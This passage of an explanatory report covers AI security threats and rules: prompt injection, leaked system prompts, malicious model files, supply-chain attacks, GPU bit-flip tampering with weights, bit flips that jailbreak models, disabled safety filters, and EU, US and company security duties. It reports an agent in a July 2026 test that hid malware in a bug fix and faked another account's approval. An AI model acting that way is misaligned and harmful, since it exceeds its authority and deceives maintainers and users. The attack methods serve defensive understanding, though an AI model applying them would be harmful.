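RAND considers these measures less reliable than most of the others on its lists, and Nasr and colleagues' later attacks on adversarial training and detectors support that view. The secret text is also a doubtful protection. Rescorla notes that people have repeatedly got models to reveal their hidden instructions, and that OWASP, a software security organisation, advises developers not to treat those instructions as secret or rely on them for security. RAND suggests changing the text periodically and whenever it leaks, but the company may not know that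 it has leaked.

A developer gets more dependable protection by running the code on an isolated machine that holds no keys and has no connection to the weights. An attacker who fools the model can still run code there, but has much less to gain.

### Malware in model files and software packages

A model file can contain ordinary malware. Some model files use pickle, a Python format that can include code the computer runs when it opens the file. An attacker can upload a malicious pickle file to a model-sharing website, and anyone who opens it carelessly runs the attacker's code. Safer formats, such as safetensors, store only the weights and a description of how to arrange them.

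A safe file format doesn't prevent backdoors, because a backdoor is part of the weights. Someone who downloads a model needs to scan the file for malware and also test the model for backdoors, for example with Microsoft's search for triggers, because a file can pass either check and fail the other.

Attackers can also tamper with the software that developers use to build and run models. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software. The package replaced a component of PyTorch-nightly, a test version of the widely used machine-learning toolkit PyTorch, and stole sensitive data from the computers that installed it. In 2024, security researchers reported attacks on Ray, software that many leading AI companies use to run their models. Flaws in Ray let attackers tamper with models, read private data and use the victims' computers to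 mine cryptocurrency.

These attacks would work on many kinds of software, but RAND thinks machine-learning software is particularly exposed. Developers write it quickly, and it relies on many components that nobody has checked. At SL4, sensitive machines can run only programs that have passed a thorough security review. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning toolkits would pass, so a company would have to put a lot of work into securing them or build its own.

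AI agents could make such attacks cheaper. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times, giving the models internet access and removing their normal safeguards. In ten of the runs, ai.rud.is reports, models acted against real targets on their own initiative. One agent offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix with a small malware installer hidden inside, then used a second account to fake another person's approval of the change. The agent had picked the wrong project, but it had carried out several steps of a supply chain attack without human direction.

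### Changing the weights directly

An intruder who can write to a company's storage can edit a model's weights without poisoning its training data. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, showed that an attacker may not need write access. They used Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that researchers had previously exploited mainly on ordinary processors. Memory stores each bit as an electric charge, in tightly packed rows. Rapidly opening one row many thousands of times can make charge leak in nearby rows, which turns a 0 into a 1 or the reverse.

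The researchers assumed that the attacker and the victim were taking turns on the same graphics chip, as customers of a cloud provider may do. The attack had three steps:

1. The attacker searched their own part of the memory for bits that would flip.
2. They released a piece of memory containing such a bit, and the victim's software immediately reused it for the model.
3. They repeatedly opened nearby rows until the bit flipped.

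The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number, and some of those bits set the number's scale. Changing the highest scale bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.1 becomes about 6,554, large enough to overwhelm the rest of the calculation.

One such flip cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57 and 80 percent to no better than guessing. These were the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, but eight attempts were usually enough to cause nearly as much damage. Two of the four flips tested changed less important bits and made almost no difference to accuracy.

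Bit flips can also lead to theft. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of tampering that wrecked the image classifiers to change the page table, the graphics chip's record of which parts of memory each program may use. This gave their program access to all of the chip's memory, including the weights of another program's language model. They went on to take control of the whole computer.

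Both attacks assumed that error correction was off. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to find and repair mistakes. In the 2025 tests, turning it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent and used about 6.5 percent of the memory. Lin and colleagues considered that a reasonable tradeoff for stopping their attack, and Nvidia also recommends error correction.

By September 2026, error correction was no longer enough. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a more intense way to open the memory rows, producing more than 7,000 times as many bit flips on the same type of chip. Error correction can repair one wrong bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but three may get through unnoticed. When it detects two, the chip takes about ten milliseconds to stop the program, and the attacker can use the altered data in that time. After about four days of preparation, the researchers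 took control of a computer with error correction on. The attack using two wrong bits worked only if a common protection for the computer's main memory was off.

The flips occurred on four Nvidia workstation chips. The team found none in its tests of chips with high-bandwidth memory, the kind used in the server chips that run most large models. The attacker also needs to run code on the same chip as the victim. These attacks are therefore a more immediate concern for a small company that rents shared workstation chips than for a leading AI developer. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers offering such chips with error correction off by default.

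Small changes to a model could be more dangerous than changes that make it get everything wrong, which a company would quickly notice. Lin and colleagues cite research in which no more than 25 carefully chosen bit flips jailbroke language models, so an attacker might be able to remove a model's refusals without affecting its other work.

A developer can detect some tampering by signing the weights. It calculates a hash of the file and signs the hash with a secret key. Each server then checks the signature before loading the model, which catches a file that someone has altered or replaced in storage. RAND recommends a similar check for security software at SL3, in which the company keeps a protected master copy, or "gold image", and frequently compares the running copies with it. But a signature checked at loading can't detect bits that flip in memory afterwards. To catch those, the server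 would have to keep rechecking the weights while the model runs. A signature also doesn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights when the developer signed them.

### When one defence increases another risk

Defences against one kind of attack can make another more attractive. Anthropic expects weight theft to become more tempting as it closes other routes to Claude. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's examples are stricter identity checks, defences against distillation, and limits on arrangements under which it keeps no record of a customer's requests.

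This argument applies mainly to attackers who could either exploit the API or steal the weights. A developer that buys answers from a reseller may be unable to break into Anthropic, and could turn to another company's model instead. Someone who wants help with a crime can use a somewhat less capable open-weight model. A strong state may have the means to steal the weights and a reason to want the newest model. Anthropic therefore has good reason to strengthen its weight security as it closes other routes, but little reason to leave them open.

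Anthropic also plans to keep requests to its most capable models for 30 days. This should help it detect attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests, including attacks by someone using a customer's stolen account. But the stored requests may contain customers' secrets, which an intruder could also steal.

### Whether attacks on models are ordinary security problems

Some researchers argue that companies should treat attacks on models much like any other security problem, because real attackers rarely use the sophisticated methods in research papers. Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with people from industry, summarized this as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the group could not find anyone who had used gradients to attack a real system.

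*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case about network intrusion detectors. An intruder doesn't have the detector's weights and usually can't send it test queries, so simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical for the intruder. The paper argues that most defences against gradient attacks add little protection for the resources they require.

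Researchers may also be testing for the wrong thing. They usually call an image classifier robust if it still classifies enough slightly altered test images correctly. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) finds it unclear how that standard applies to systems in use, where attackers have other options. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known cases described as real-world attacks. Some would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. In others, academics carried out the attack, and it was unclear who else would have a reason to.

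This is good evidence about how attackers worked, but it doesn't show that ordinary security is enough. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes to a malicious file and keep the ones that work best, which exploits the same weakness in the model without using gradients. Most prompt injections don't use gradients either, since people can write them in plain English. Much of the evidence also concerns classifiers and comes from before companies connected language models to email and payment systems. By 2026, researchers had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

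Whether attackers can see the detector's weights also depends on the company's other defences. Gradient attacks become much more practical if a thief takes the weights or if the company built the detector on an open-weight model.

Those who want separate security methods for AI models argue that developers can't patch flaws in models the way they patch ordinary software. Rescorla agrees that nobody knows how to eliminate these flaws, but he says the best current practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage, which is standard security engineering. Developers still need specialists to find the flaws and make them harder to exploit, even if permissions and isolation provide much of the protection.

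### Dividing the work

The distinction is useful for deciding who should fix a problem and how to test the fix. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a bug report, and a company's coding agent reads it:

| Step in the attack | Who can fix it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the instruction and runs a command | The model team, but only in part | Repeated attacks designed for the current model and its defences |
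| The command finds a key to the weight storage | The security team | A search of the agent's machine for keys, and a check of what each one opens |
| The attacker uses the key to copy the weights | The security team | An attempt by the company's own testers to copy them |
| The attacker uses the weights to find jailbreaks for the live service | The model team, but only in part | Attacks by testers who have the weights |

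The security team can confirm that it has removed the key, but the model team can only estimate how often the agent will be fooled, and has to measure again when the model changes.

The distinction becomes misleading when each team looks only at its own steps. A 1 percent success rate for prompt injection may be acceptable for an agent that can only summarise public web pages, but would be far too high for one that can publish software, as Cline's agent indirectly could. The model team can measure the rate but can't judge the danger without knowing what the agent's permissions allow.

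A defence built for a model can also fail simply because it is switched off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons blocked nothing for outside workers who rated Claude's answers. About 50,000 of these workers, vetted only by the companies that supplied them, held roughly 133 million exchanges with Claude in that time. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no sign of worrying misuse, as ai.rud.is reports. A routine check that the filters were on would have revealed the problem, which testing them against new jailbreaks would have missed.

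## What laws, standards and company policies require

Most laws on AI security specify what companies must protect but let them choose the methods. Companies' own policies describe methods in more detail, but companies can rewrite those policies. Some of these laws and policies require more resistance to attack than anyone knows how to provide.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Many of its duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software used to decide university admissions or assess whether someone is likely to repay a loan. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle.

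Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with the pre-trained components a developer builds on), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model.

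The list doesn't mention weight theft by name, but Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the paragraph as covering it because the theft of sensitive information breaches confidentiality. They also think jailbreaks fit better under cybersecurity than under robustness, which the Act uses for accidents. For example, diagnostic software has a robustness problem if it is confused by slightly different images from a hospital's new X-ray machine, but a cybersecurity problem if someone alters the images on purpose.

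Nolte and colleagues point out that an older EU law, the Cybersecurity Act, counts both as cybersecurity. The difference matters because a certificate under the older law can show that a system meets whatever parts of the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement the certificate covers. They also criticise the AI Act for not defining "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance, and for regulating whole systems when researchers mostly test models. That last mismatch could help providers, because a loan system built on an easily fooled model might still be resilient if a person checks every unusual application.

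Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. The Commission asked two European standards bodies to write them by April 2025. A provider that follows an approved standard will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. In early 2025, Nolte and colleagues expected the work on the standards to take a few years.

Providers don't have to comply with Article 15 yet. Its duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That law postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives a date of 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

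### The EU's rules for the most capable models

Separate rules already apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the most capable models on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to test them with adversarial attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025, according to *Article 55*, an online copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks. The institute explains in its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

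Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't name any particular attack. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions leaks, model theft and the circumvention of safety measures, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own.

Suppose a bank's supplier builds a loan-scoring system on a leading company's language model. The company already has to protect the model against theft and test it with adversarial attacks. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act won't require the supplier to defend the loan system against data poisoning until December 2027.

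A developer can show that it complies with Article 55 by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show another adequate way of complying. CSET describes the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

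The Code requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its protections should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. A company that expects attacks by foreign intelligence agencies, as the leading developers do, would struggle to justify leaving them out. The Code doesn't require a specific RAND security level, but it cites RAND's study as an example of guidance companies can compare their measures with.

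An appendix lists the measures for reaching the goal:

- **Keeping track of copies.** The company maintains a register of every device and location that stores the weights, with alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device.
- **Encrypting the weights.** The company encrypts them in transit and in storage, and uses confidential computing "as appropriate" while a model is running.
- **Limiting access.** The company reviews who and what can reach the weights at least every six months, and hardens the interfaces, for example by limiting how fast outputs can leave.
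- **Guarding against insiders.** The company checks the backgrounds of people who could read or change the weights, and isolates its models so that they can't copy themselves out.
- **Checking training data.** The company looks for signs that someone has tampered with it.

The company can replace any of these measures with an alternative that achieves the same aim. They include confidential computing and tests of employees' integrity, which RAND doesn't require until SL4. But following the Code isn't enough to reach SL4, because RAND also requires isolated storage and hardware-enforced limits at that level.

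Models are exempt from the security requirements if anyone can download the weights of a more capable model. This makes sense for theft, because a thief could legally download the better model instead. But the exemption also removes the duty to check training data for tampering, and a poisoned model can harm its users even if a better one is available.

### California and the US government

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" presumably means the developer hasn't published the weights, so the weights of a model available only through an API would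 still count as unreleased.

The weights clause covers intruders who copy the weights or edit them in storage. It doesn't clearly cover data poisoning, because the developer itself makes the harmful change during authorised training. Distillation also seems to fall outside the clause, since the copier never receives the weights.

California's SB 53 requires developers to describe their security but sets no minimum level of security. The legislature had the limited aim of creating "more transparency", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of *California SB 53* (2025). Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) examined the bill in August 2025, before its final amendments, and scored it higher for security than for robustness because it protected weights but had no specific requirements for robustness testing.

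No federal law appears to impose a similar duty on the leading developers as a group. Federal agencies have mostly issued advice. In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published guidance on AI data security. It covers untrustworthy data suppliers, poisoned data, and data that gradually stops resembling what a system processes in use, and recommends tracking where data came from and using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes.

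NIST, which published the taxonomy of attacks, has been adapting its general security guidance to AI. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of a "Cyber AI Profile", which covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. It has also been working on AI versions of its standard catalogue of security controls. Private companies can choose to follow this guidance, or a customer can require them to in a contract.

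### The UK code and the standard based on it

The UK's voluntary 2025 code of practice for AI cyber security has 13 principles, covering a system's life from design to disposal. It applies to ordinary businesses that build or run AI systems as well as to leading developers. Its provisions include proportionate protection of weights that need to stay confidential, security testing before release, and controls on APIs, such as limits on how often someone can query a model.

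The code acknowledges that developers who use public data may not discover that it was poisoned until after training, if at all. It asks them to record where the data came from and how they used it.

ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard. A company can now ask suppliers in several countries to meet the same requirements. But following the ETSI standard doesn't automatically satisfy Article 15 of the AI Act, because the Commission asked two other bodies to write the standards for the Act.

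### Which duties cover which attack

| Text | Weight theft | Copying by query | Data poisoning | Adversarial inputs | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Covered, on Nolte and colleagues' reading | Probably covered as a confidentiality attack | Named | Named | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | Not named | Not named | Adversarial testing | Binding; enforceable since August 2026 |
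| EU Code of Practice | Security goal and a list of measures | Output limits, meant mainly to stop leaks of weights | Checks for tampering | Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" | Voluntary way to comply with Article 55 |
| California's SB 53 | Published practices for unreleased weights | Not clearly covered | Not clearly covered | Published safeguards against catastrophic risks | Binding |
| US guidance on AI data security | Not its subject | Not its subject | Main subject | Not its subject | Advice |
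| UK code and ETSI standard | Proportionate protection | Controls on APIs | Records of where data came from | Security testing | Voluntary |

The rules are weakest on copying a model by querying it. The joint US advisory on distillation recommended defences but imposed no duties. The gap between the law and the evidence is widest for poisoning. Researchers have planted backdoors in language models, but the only binding text in the table that mentions poisoning doesn't apply until December 2027, and then only to high-risk systems.

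### Duties that no method can guarantee

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets a stricter requirement for attacks than for accidents. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but it "shall be resilient" against outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities. If the second requirement is read literally, a system that depended on an image classifier or a language model could not meet it, because certified defences either cover only small changes to an input or would need far too much computation for a large language model.

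The next sentence of Article 15(5) limits the duty to technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a court would probably ask whether the provider had taken reasonable precautions, not whether an attack had succeeded. But the provider can't know in advance how much precaution is enough. A standard could help by requiring providers to test with adaptive attacks, using a stated amount of effort, and to limit what the system can do when the model fails. A required score on a fixed list of attacks would be easier to check but would be a much weaker measure of security.

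The Code of Practice requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. A company with a closed model can monitor its customers and control any fine-tuning they do, but a company that publishes its weights can do neither. It would have to rely on something else, such as showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The Code also tells companies to consider a model's release strategy and to leave a safety margin in case attackers get around the safeguards.

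Other duties are easier to meet because they require an action instead of a result. An auditor can confirm that a company has a register of its weights or has checked its training data for tampering, although a properly done check can still miss poisoned data.

### What the leading developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that links stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities.

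| Company and policy | Security standard | When it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its existing "ASL-3" protections or better | The model could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons | Company plan |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Roughly RAND SL4 | The model could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research | Recommendation for the whole industry |
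| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Security Level 2+" | The model reaches a critical level of ability that people could misuse | Company standard |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimise" the risk | Before deployment for "High" ability; also during development for "Critical" ability | Company standard, under revision in August 2026 |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. For a model that could replace scarce weapons experts, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its current ones. For the industry, it recommends security of roughly SL4 for such a model, but says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. For a model that could automate AI research, Anthropic also promises ambitious security research projects and central logs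 of all critical development work.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed that the recommendations name SL4 and cover insiders up to the chief executive. Anthropic hasn't promised to carry out those parts by itself. Since May 2025, its ASL-3 standard has excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers it aims to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the danger it had in mind, large numbers of people using an unguarded model, was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak than from theft. That argument is fair for amateurs who want help with a weapon, but Anthropic can block a jailbreak it discovers and can't take back stolen weights.

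Security Level 2+ in the latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds on RAND's SL2 by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. RAND assigns roughly those attackers to SL3, so Google DeepMind may be aiming to stop the same people without adopting RAND's full list of measures. METR, which evaluates AI models, sets a goal of at least SL3 in its example *Safety & Security Framework*.

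OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes what the safeguards should achieve. OpenAI rates abilities "High" if they could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous and "Critical" if they could create new ones. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that High ability triggers security controls, but that the framework hadn't yet specified the response to Critical ability. This became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI said its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

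### The effect of rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all linked their security to what the rest of the industry does. Anthropic used to promise to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It now argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*. Google DeepMind (2025) presented its security levels as the minimum the whole field should apply.

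The argument has some force for weight theft. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and a thief has a 5 percent chance of stealing each of the first two and a 50 percent chance of stealing the third. If the attempts are independent, the thief has about a 55 percent chance of getting at least one. If the first two developers cut their risk to 1 percent each, that chance falls only to 51 percent.

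This argument is much weaker for a company whose model is well ahead of the others, because a thief can't get the same abilities elsewhere. Anthropic partly accepts this. It says that if it clearly leads with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors if there is strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk. Both promises depend on Anthropic's judgement of where its rivals stand, and it acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to judge this.

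Rivals' behaviour is also a poor reason to postpone cheap measures such as hardware keys and a register of copies, which protect a company's investment whatever its competitors do.

### Who can enforce the promises

A company policy can influence behaviour without being legally binding. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that one of their original aims was to make companies work urgently on protections because falling short in public would be embarrassing. He argues that this aim didn't require ironclad commitments.

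The risk of embarrassment puts less pressure on a company to meet a security standard if the company can change the standard before missing it. Anthropic's published list of changes shows that in October 2024 it removed a commitment to protect models at its lower security level against distillation, on the grounds that those models weren't yet dangerous enough. In its latest policy, Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. It also promises an outside review roughly once a year, but the reviewer will check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its security worked.

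SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and California can seek penalties if it doesn't. But the developer writes the framework and can remove details from the public version to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether the developer has followed the framework. The EU's AI Office is better placed to check, because signatories to the Code must give it their reports on each model's security, with redactions only where national security law requires them.

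Companies have also begun to separate their legal compliance from their broader promises. OpenAI (2026) published a "Frontier Governance Framework" in May to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements. Regulators can therefore enforce the compliance documents, but the most ambitious goals remain voluntary.

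Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026 and written mainly for the US federal government, proposes stronger rules for large developers. They would have to maintain a security programme against outsiders and insiders, test it regularly with simulated attacks, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found. They would also have to report any theft of weights within 15 days, and would get official channels for sharing information about distillation.

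The proposal sets no minimum security level and says only that protection should match the consequences of a breach. It recommends fines for companies that skip required evaluations, don't publish a safety framework or fail to report incidents, but it doesn't list failing to keep the weights secure as grounds for a fine.
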